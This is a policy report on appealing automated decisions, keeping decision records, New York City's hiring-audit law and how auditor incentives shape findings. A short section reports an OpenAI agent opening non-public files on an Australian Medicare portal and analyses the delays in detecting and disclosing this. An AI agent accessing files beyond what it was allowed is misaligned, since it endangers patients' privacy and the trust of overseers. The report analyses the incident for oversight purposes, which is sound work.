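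Kaminski and Urban want an individual right in addition to general regulation of AI. This partly answers Edwards and Veale's worry that individual rights put the work on people who can't do it. Robodebt supports both sides, because individual appeals revealed that the method was unlawful but could not stop it.

The EU's Digital Services Act is more specific than the GDPR. It lets users challenge an online platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. They have at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, either free or for a small fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees.

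However, the independent body's decision isn't binding. A platform has to engage with the dispute in good faith but may leave the post down. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring platforms to report how many disputes went to these bodies, how they ended and the share in which the platform carried out the decision. That last figure covers the sixth step of the funnel, which most appeal statistics leave out, but it doesn't show whether the platform changed the filter that removed the post. Since users choose what to dispute, a reversal rate from these bodies also has the same weakness as the one from Medicare Advantage.

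### Choices in the design of an appeal

**Automatic referral** sends a case to the next reviewer without the person having to ask. It helps most at the third step, because nobody drops out for lack of strength or advice. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) describes a version that Britain had before 2013. A benefits appeal went first to the department, and if the department did not revise its decision, the case continued to the tribunal with no further action by the claimant. Since then, claimants have had to ask for reconsideration and then lodge a separate appeal. The government wanted to settle disputes earlier and spare the tribunals unnecessary work, but a lower caseload can also mean that people with good cases have given up.

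Medicare Advantage automatically refers a denial to an independent reviewer only after a first appeal, so the 88.5 percent of denials that nobody appeals are never referred. Referring every denial would mean nearly nine times as many cases. Referral also helps only if the reviewer corrects wrong denials. The reviewer overturned 7.1 percent of the denials it received in 2016 and 3.0 percent in 2022, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals*. Perhaps insurers had already conceded the strong cases, or perhaps the reviewer deferred to the insurers. Having other doctors examine a sample of its decisions could help determine which.

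**Suspending the decision** during the appeal protects people who would gain little from a late correction. Suppose an agency stops a benefit of €200 a week for 100 people, all of whom appeal. The appeals take ten weeks and 40 people win. Without suspension, those 40 go ten weeks without money they were entitled to. With it, the agency pays €120,000 to the 60 who lose, and may struggle to recover it. Suspension also encourages hopeless appeals, though it gives the agency a reason to decide all appeals faster. It makes most sense when the decision takes away something the person lives on. It helps less when a patient is waiting for care to begin, because a short deadline for the appeal matters more then.

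Some claimants of Employment and Support Allowance, another British benefit, could receive payments while they appealed, but not while they waited for the mandatory reconsideration that came before an appeal. In 2020, in a case brought by a claimant named Connor, the High Court ruled that the department could not lawfully delay these claimants' access to the tribunal by requiring a reconsideration first.

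A reviewer who has not seen the score is more likely to examine the case afresh. Timms (2024), in *Personal Independence Payment*, told parliament that the DWP already assigns reconsiderations to a different decision-maker, who considers all available evidence and contacts the claimant if necessary. But a second recruiter who sees the same low score may repeat the first one's mistake. Buçinca and colleagues' work on cognitive forcing suggests that hiding the score would help, but their experiments did not involve appeals, so the benefit here is plausible but unproven.

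Hiding the score permanently would make it harder to discover what went wrong. The reviewer could instead record a decision first, then see the score and explain any difference. If she then changes her decision, the organisation should keep both the original and the revised one. Without both, it can't tell whether she remembered something relevant after seeing the score or simply gave in to it.

**Group complaints** let many people share the cost of a challenge and dispute the method itself. One Robodebt recipient could win by showing that his own debt was wrong, whereas a group could argue that nobody should owe a debt calculated that way. Recipients brought a class action, which ended in a settlement. Group complaints work less well when the facts differ from person to person, and they can be slow. After three years, the policyholders suing Cigna and UnitedHealth are still seeking permission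 to represent others.

**Re-examining similar cases** is the only one of these choices that can reach people who never complained. Once an appeal reveals a faulty rule, the organisation searches its records for everyone the rule affected. It can check those cases itself or write to people and ask them to come forward.

The DWP did both after a Supreme Court judgment in July 2019 widened what counts as social support in PIP assessments. DWP's *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026) reports that the department identified about 326,000 people who were most likely to gain and set out to review their cases itself. To another 275,000, who could benefit only from a narrower part of the judgment, it sent letters inviting them to get in touch. About 4,800 asked for a review, or 1.7 percent. The department also checked about 31,000 cases in this second group where the person had died or was terminally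 ill. It made about 220 payments, worth £1.3 million in total. (The report prints these results under the first group's heading, but the number of letters matches the second.)

The small number of payments could mean that hardly anyone in the second group was owed money, in which case sending letters was a sensible way to avoid hundreds of thousands of pointless reviews. It could also mean that people didn't realise a letter about the timing of social support applied to them. The department could have found out by reviewing a random sample of 1,000 people who didn't reply. If it had found that none of them was owed money, it could have been 95 percent confident that fewer than about 800 of all those who didn't reply had missed out.

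## Whether records lead to a remedy

An organisation can go back to everyone harmed by a faulty rule only if its records let it find them. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, sets a demanding standard for such records. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see the limits of what it settled, work it out again and challenge it. The record must also be true. For the warehouse applicant, whose two years running a depot the software treated as a gap, that calls for at least seven things:

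| What the record contains | What nobody can do without it |
|---|---|
| The person affected | Find her case, or tell her about a mistake |
| The inputs | See that the software read her depot job as a gap |
| The software version | Find other applicants who met the same fault |
| The output | Compare her score with the pass mark |
| What the reviewer saw and did | Tell whether the recruiter had her CV or only her score |
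| The final outcome | Check whether an override reached her |
| Any complaint | Connect her objection with similar ones |

Brandes argues that decision-makers should make the record when they decide, because a reader can't tell a record made later from an after-the-fact justification. American courts follow a similar rule when they review government agencies, judging a decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time.

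### A complete log that identifies nobody

The provider's server might log the time, a request number, the software version and the score for every application, while the employer keeps names and results in a separate database without the request numbers. If the applicant asked about her rejection, the employer could see that the server scored 1,800 applications on the night after she applied, but not which score was hers. The employer could truthfully say that it logs every decision, but she still couldn't learn her score, let alone prove that the software misread her job title.

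The employer could connect the two systems by giving each application a random reference number, storing it in both and including it in the rejection email. This would also keep the applicant's name out of the server log. The log would still need the data the software took from her CV, because a score alone doesn't show what went wrong.

Logs can also leave out people's role in a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs mostly record system events, such as inputs, outputs and errors, although many serious failures come from confusion over who was in charge or whether anyone exercised oversight. It proposes recording who had authority at each point, what the overseer did and how people repaired mistakes. The paper illustrates this with an invented hiring process, so it remains unclear whether such logs lead to more corrections.

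Software can check that a record has the right fields, but not that their contents are useful or true. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, with one defect in each version, and ran them through an automatic format check. The check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the rule and the route for a challenge were blank. To find out whether a record is true, someone has to compare it with outside evidence, such as the email the applicant received.

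### Who has to act on a record

Even a good record helps only if someone reads it and has a duty to act on what it shows. Someone also has to tell the affected person, who may not know that anything went wrong. If the organisation does none of this, that person or a court must be able to obtain the record. These jobs may fall to different organisations. In the warehouse case, the provider holds the log and the employer has the applicant's address, and each may regard the other's part as none of its concern.

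Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, to monitoring the system once it is on the market and to the deployer's own monitoring. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for hiring software. The aai-institute's *Record-keeping* advises developers to decide what to record based on the system's purpose and a risk assessment.

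datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* explains that Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. An employer may control no logs if the software runs on the provider's servers.

Under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. A regulator can also obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*.

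But none of these articles requires hiring logs to identify the applicant or specifies how often anyone must read them. They don't require an employer to tell her about a mistake it finds in her entry, and they don't give her a right to see the entry. Article 26(11) only entitles her to know that a high-risk system is in use. She can still ask for her data under the GDPR and for an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, but a data request will produce little if the employer can't tell which log lines are hers.

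Six months is also short compared with a legal dispute. The Austrian woman who challenged her credit rating was still in court more than five years after her first victory. An employer should therefore suspend deletion of records for any contested case, and for similar cases once it suspects a common fault. It has some time to arrange this, because Article 12 has been postponed to December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

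*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into practical checks. One covers whether the organisation maintains and reviews tamper-evident logs, and another covers whether users can report problems or contest outcomes. Both are sensible, but an organisation could pass them and still be unable to find the log entry for a person who complains.

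### Horizon: records the defendants could not get

Between 2000 and 2013, the UK Post Office prosecuted people who worked in its branches, using figures from Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. People decided whom to prosecute, but they relied on Horizon's figures to prove that money was missing. In the first volume of its report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could show losses that weren't real. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and thousands more were held liable for losses that did not exist.

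Fujitsu's records could have helped defendants test the figures. In *Expert Report Volume 2*, written for the Inquiry, the barrister Duncan Atkinson (2023) examined 20 of the prosecutions. He found that the Post Office failed to recognise its duty to obtain and consider material from Fujitsu, and that it did not adequately disclose the data underlying its case, including records known as ARQ data. It seemed to expect defendants to identify clearly what was wrong with Horizon first. Atkinson considered this unreasonable, because defendants could not be expected to know, whereas the prosecution could test the data.

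Reports of problems in one case could have helped defendants in others. At a Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) hearing, counsel read out Atkinson's account of a letter from the MP Jacqui Smith to the Post Office in December 2009. In the letter, Smith connected the case of her constituent, Mr Wilson, with similar problems in the cases of Hughie Thomas and Seema Misra. Atkinson saw no evidence that anyone had considered disclosing material across the cases.

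In at least three of the 20 prosecutions, the Post Office accepted a guilty plea to an alternative charge instead of theft, on condition that the defendant repaid the money and did not criticise Horizon in mitigation. The second condition would have kept the defendant's complaint about the system from the sentencing judge.

Atkinson's conclusions are expert evidence, and he had few papers for some of the cases. But the Post Office itself later accepted in the Court of Appeal that it had not disclosed the full position on Horizon's reliability, and that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch data without the postmaster's knowledge. A defendant would therefore have needed records of Fujitsu's interventions as well as of the branch's transactions.

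The Inquiry's remaining findings are overdue. *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), an article on the journalist's blog Post Office Scandal, reported that they were highly unlikely to appear before September 2026. Courts quashed the first convictions in 2020, two decades after the prosecutions began. By 30 September 2026, redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

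### The Transparency Database: records that lead to no one

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, such as removing a post, to the European Commission's Transparency Database, which anyone can consult. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database revolutionary compared with earlier transparency reports, which gave only totals covering six months or more.

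Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353.12 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days. They compared the records with one another and with the platforms' own transparency reports, and found many inconsistencies. X, formerly Twitter, had the most. Some of the problems came from the database's structure, which did not fully suit what the platforms had to report.

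According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), X's transparency reports indicated some automated moderation, but its database entries showed none. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but no fully automated actions in the database. Researchers could spot these conflicts because the platforms had described the same activity twice. The comparison would not reveal a false account that a platform gave in both places.

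The database is also a poor starting point for a remedy. Brandes drew up ten questions that a decision record should answer, and found that the database's format covers four fully, two partly and four not at all. One of those left out is how to challenge the decision. He also examined 25 real statements, each from a different platform, and 18 had no free text explaining why the content broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded it with Brandes checking the results, so it can't show how common the problem is.

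Users may still have the missing information, because the platform must tell them directly how to seek redress. But the public entries contain no personal data, so a researcher who finds a suspicious batch of removals can't warn the people affected or see whether any of them complained and won. Leaving out names is a reasonable protection for users, but it means that only the platform can use a pattern in the database to correct individual decisions, and someone has to make it do so.

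### The Medicare portal: a delay in telling

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

According to these dates, the company discovered the agent's action 32 to 91 days after it happened, and the government heard about it another 10 to 40 days later. The first delay could mean that nobody read a log of the agent's activity, that the log didn't mark the access as unusual, or that there was no adequate log. Better logging might have shortened that delay, but it would not have shortened the second, because by then the company knew.

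Some of that time may have gone into finding out which files the agent had opened, and an early warning with wrong details can itself cause problems. But a company can say that it is investigating before it has finished. The GDPR, for comparison, normally requires an organisation to notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a personal data breach, but allows it to supply details later. If any of the files concern identifiable patients, the company should tell those patients as well as a government, because they may need to protect themselves.

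### What fuller logs cost

A record that could fully support the warehouse applicant's claim would contain her work history, her score and a copy of what the recruiter saw. An employer with 10,000 applicants would hold 10,000 such records, most of which nobody would ever need. Each one could leak, or someone could use it for a purpose the applicant never expected. The GDPR requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. A reasonable compromise is to delete most full records after a set period, keep contested ones until the dispute ends, and restrict who can link reference numbers to names.

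Detailed logs also put reviewers under surveillance. A record of every click can show that the recruiter never opened a file, but his manager can use the same record to rank staff by speed, as Cigna reportedly did with its doctors through scorecards. People may then change what they record. In a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, cited by Brandes, some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events in favourable categories or falsified entries. But most of those who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation described the change as positive.

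Reviewers can benefit from records too. If an employer blames a recruiter for a wrongful rejection, the recruiter's best defence may be a log showing that the screen offered no way to override it. This is a reason to give reviewers access to their own entries. The employer could also use detailed logs only to investigate particular errors, and monitor workload through team averages, so that an honest record of a missed error doesn't immediately count against the reviewer.

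### Tracing harms back and anomalies forward

An organisation can test its records in two directions. In one, it starts with people it knows it has harmed, such as those who won an appeal, and tries to find the record of each decision. The person searching should have only what the claimant would have, such as a name, a date and a rejection email. Some cases should be near the end of the retention period. The table shows invented results for 30 wrongful rejections, with a limit of two working days for each search.

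| What the searcher found | Cases out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The applicant's log entry and score | 26 |
| The inputs | 22 |
| The software version | 25 |
| What the recruiter saw and did | 9 |
| The final outcome | 28 |
| The complaint, connected to the decision | 12 |
| All of these | 5 |

An employer that checked only for log entries would report success in 26 cases, although it could fully reconstruct only five. Repairs should begin with the recruiter's part, where the count is low. The employer should also have test claimants request their records in the ordinary way, because a file that its staff can find may never reach the person who asks for it.

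This test misses people who were harmed and never complained. The other test starts from recorded anomalies, such as a burst of two-second approvals or a sudden rise in rejections. For each anomaly, someone independent first decides whether it harmed anyone. The tester then looks for evidence that somebody read the entry, identified the people affected, told them, and corrected or compensated for the harm. In the Horizon case, this would have meant starting from a bug known to Fujitsu and asking which branches it had affected and who had told them. The tester should also check a random sample of ordinary entries, since the most harmful errors may not look unusual in the log.

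Both tests should record dates. The time from record to remedy includes the time it takes for someone to read the entry, decide what to do, tell the affected person and put things right. Measuring these stages separately shows who is holding up the correction. If a new fault makes the software wrongly reject two applicants a day, and someone checks the log every 90 days, then on average the fault will run for 45 days and affect 90 people before the next check. With weekly checks, the averages fall to three and a half days and seven people, provided the person checking recognises the fault at once.

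An average delay can mislead if it leaves out cases in which nothing happened. Suppose the tester follows 40 harmful anomalies and finds that the employer remedied 15, with a median delay of 12 days, and never acted on the other 25. The 12-day figure covers only the 15 remedied cases, so the employer should also report how many harmful anomalies remain unremedied after 30, 90 and 180 days, and how soon the records of the oldest ones are due to be deleted.

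## What New York's mandatory hiring audits measured

An employer that never reads its logs may still learn about a fault from an outside audit. In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers must publish the results, so researchers and a state auditor could check what the requirement produced.

### What the law requires

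New York City's Local Law 144, passed in late 2021, forbids employers and employment agencies to use an *automated employment decision tool* unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), issued by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), sets out what the auditor must calculate. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

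The law covers a tool if it uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The department's rule limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. If the warehouse employer gave an applicant's score and her CV equal weight, it could reasonably conclude that the law did not apply.

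According to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*, the law covers hiring and promotion but not pay or dismissal. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve auditors.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the notice as informing candidates of a right to opt out by requesting another selection process. But Wright and colleagues explain that the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it, for instance because the candidate has a disability.

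### Selection rates and impact ratios

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor calculates a *scoring rate*, the share of the group that scores above the median of everyone in the sample. The auditor then compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group

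If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84. Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. This *four-fifths rule* is a rule of thumb, and a higher ratio does not prove that the method is lawful. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum. An employer whose tool selects Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants can comply by publishing that result, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

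The ratio also doesn't measure whether individual decisions were right. A tool that picked applicants at random from large groups would have ratios close to 1 but would reject many qualified people. The warehouse applicant's misread job title would affect the ratio noticeably only if the same mistake affected one sex or ethnic group much more than others. The law does not require auditors to examine age or disability.

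For tools that give scores, comparing how many men and women score above the median can also hide a disparity among the people the employer selects. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1. The employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 14 are men and 6 are women. The ratio at that cut-off is 0.43, but the law doesn't require anyone to calculate it.

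### Null compliance

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues report these results:

| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
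| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers posted both an audit report and a notice. The students searching for these documents often ran out of time, after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. Employers had put the documents in website footers, in FAQs and among unrelated legal disclaimers. Some employers may also have emailed notices to applicants, which the students would not have seen.

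The 95 percent of employers that posted no audit may not all have broken the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have an audit that it has chosen to hide. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders don't know whether the law applies to an employer, so they can't tell whether it is violating the law. Researchers can count the employers that comply openly, but they can't calculate a rate of non-compliance.

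The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had posted an audit but argued at length that its tool was not covered.

The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also drew it from a list to which they had added employers they already knew had published audits, which would tend to raise the share with an audit.

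The published results were suspiciously good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Most of the tools may have treated the groups similarly, but employers also had a reason to withhold bad results. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An audit with a low ratio would give the plaintiff evidence, and publishing it doesn't protect the employer from being sued. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

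### What the auditors said

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners in the second half of 2023. Most liked the aim of the law but thought it did not work well. Those who knew how the city had drafted it said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools it covers. In public comments on the rules, civil society groups had often asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the phrase, and it stayed. (Some of the paper's authors had themselves submitted comments, so they were not neutral observers of that dispute.)

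The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor usually holds the data. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted giving them access, sometimes citing confidentiality agreements. One auditor said getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles to compliance.

The data auditors did receive could be poor. The rules forbid auditors to guess applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said some still inferred both from names. One client with no data on sex had assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female. Some clients thought they could not be biased if they did not collect data on ethnicity. The auditor who called vendor cooperation an obstacle also said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

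In the same interviews, several audit firms also told Wright and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This supports the suspicion that the published ratios are better than the unpublished ones, but the evidence is testimony from a few people in a small industry, and nobody has compared the two sets of results.

### What 116 audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest collection of these audits. The researchers searched for hundreds of hours and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had posted a report. Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the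 counts.

In this collection, 53 percent of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found that 9 of 386 ratios (2.3 percent) were that low. The percentages differ partly because the first is a share of audits and the second a share of ratios, and each audit can contain 20 or more ratios. If low ratios were scattered at random at that 2.3 percent rate, about 38 percent of audits with 20 ratios would have at least one. The later collection was also larger. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

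Some demographic data were missing in 83 percent of the audits. Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and the auditor then leaves them out of the ratios, which can change the result substantially. The law requires the summary to state how many people the auditor left out, but not how many of them the tool selected.

Suppose the tool that selected 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women also assessed 40 applicants who didn't record their sex, and selected 8 of them. The table shows what the ratio would be under different assumptions about the sex of those 40 people.

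| The 40 unrecorded applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.84 |
| Half men and half women, with 4 of each selected | 54 of 120 | 46 of 120 | 0.85 |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 140 | 0.71 |
| All men | 58 of 140 | 42 of 100 | 1.01 |

The published ratio of 0.84 is therefore compatible with no difference between men and women, a small one, or one large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. It's unlikely that all 40 were women, but the ratio would fall below 0.8 if at least 28 were, assuming the tool selected a fifth of the women and a fifth of the men among them.

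Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for the real audits, without knowing how many of the unrecorded applicants each tool had selected. For a group with *s* selected applicants out of *n*, and *x* applicants of unknown group, they set these limits:

s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

They then divided both limits by the rate of the most selected group. If all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the figure was 28 percent. These percentages count possible failures, so they do not show that the tools discriminated, but they undermine some companies' claims. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants.

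Small groups were often left out of the ratios for another reason. According to the law firm Seyfarth, an auditor may exclude a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, provided the summary still gives the group's numbers. This avoids ratios based on a handful of people, but it accounted for the missing fifth of the ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues read, mostly those for Indigenous applicants.

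Pooled data can hide what happens at one employer. The rules let employers that use the same tool combine their records. Suppose one employer's version of the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5. If its auditor adds data from other employers, where the tool selected 450 of 900 men and 440 of 900 women, the ratio rises to 0.94. Readers of the real audits often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted them. Four employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to contain results from the same analyses, which pooling may explain.

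Audits use **test data** when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. Sixteen percent of reports used it, 75 percent used records of real applicants, and the rest were unclear. Some audits used applicant scores from a random-number generator. These audits can't detect bias, because random scores will differ little between large groups whatever the tool does with real people.

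Employers and auditors often replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool improved. Of the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could match only 13 with a report from 2024. Even then, a missing version number could make it impossible to tell whether the tool had changed or only the data had.

Some audits contained errors. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, but 54 percent of the audits reported at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. However, most of the problems Gerchick and colleagues describe arose in audits that followed the rules.

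### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller judged that enforcement "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and conducted the HireVue ones described above. Job seekers also can't complain about a tool unless they know an employer used it, and employers that ignore the notice requirement are the least likely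 to tell them.

The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. If all 17 were real, the department had found at most about 6 percent of the violations. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office on these cases. The companies came from lists that Cornell and ACLU researchers had compiled of employers with published audits, so neither review covered employers that had published none.

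The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and does not receive most of them would see little evidence either way. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better handling of complaints and more technical help with reviewing audits. But it declined to research why so few people complain, to look for violations proactively, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

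The department has gained staff and money since then. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450. In September Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In the autumn the department also issued a policy statement warning companies about algorithms that harm consumers or workers, and proposed a rule to stop companies escaping liability under consumer protection law by blaming their technology. Its largest settlement of the year, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay. More data scientists would help the department check hiring audits only if it assigns them to that work.

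### What the law achieved

Before the law, outsiders had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. They now have an open dataset of 116 audits. The dataset is flawed and probably unrepresentative, but researchers could identify its flaws because employers had to publish something. The law also created work for auditors, and Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations. Some of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed said the audits had led clients to document their systems and discuss them internally for the first time. One called the law "the first pancake", meaning a first attempt that usually turns out badly but is necessary for later ones.

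Some employers stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the software. A recruiter working without it may be more or less biased than the software was, and Local Law 144 does not require an audit of that recruiter's decisions.

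No study has shown that the law reduced discrimination. Null compliance makes such a study very difficult, because researchers would need to know which employers use the tools and have comparable results from before and after the law. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

The two academic studies of published audits recommend changes that would make a similar law easier to check. Both call for a central public collection of audits. Wright and colleagues would also apply the law to any tool that ranks or scores applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give the result. Gerchick and colleagues would also require employers to keep old reports online and auditors to publish the selection rate for applicants whose race or sex is unknown.

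Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers must also give notice that they use AI. Unlike a New York employer, an Illinois employer can't satisfy the law by publishing a bad ratio. But someone still has to discover the discriminatory effect, and a rejected applicant who knows only that the employer used AI has no selection rates to compare.

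## What makes an audit reliable and its findings binding

Suppose the warehouse employer hires an auditor to examine its screening software. Five choices made before the audit starts largely determine whether the auditor finds that the software misreads foreign job titles, and whether anyone then fixes it.

| Choice | How it can leave the fault in place |
|---|---|
| Who selects and pays the auditor | The employer picks a firm known for clean reports |
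| What question the auditor answers | The contract asks only whether men and women get similar scores |
| What the auditor may see | She receives the scores but not the CVs |
| Who reads the report | It goes to the legal department, which files it |
| Who must act on it | The provider has no duty to change the software's vocabulary |

One bad choice in how an audit is set up can be enough to make it fail. An auditor who has every CV a hiring system processed may still keep quiet about a fault for fear of losing the client, and a frank report achieves nothing if the client just files it away.

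### Who selects and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits of factories. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement over two years.

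The old system had many safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

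The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers chose about half of them at random and assigned each an auditor whom the plant could not replace. These auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

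The colleges also repeated some readings at plants under the old system. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, the plants' own auditors reported 7 percent of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 percent. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

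Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were less likely to report compliance where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the scheme.

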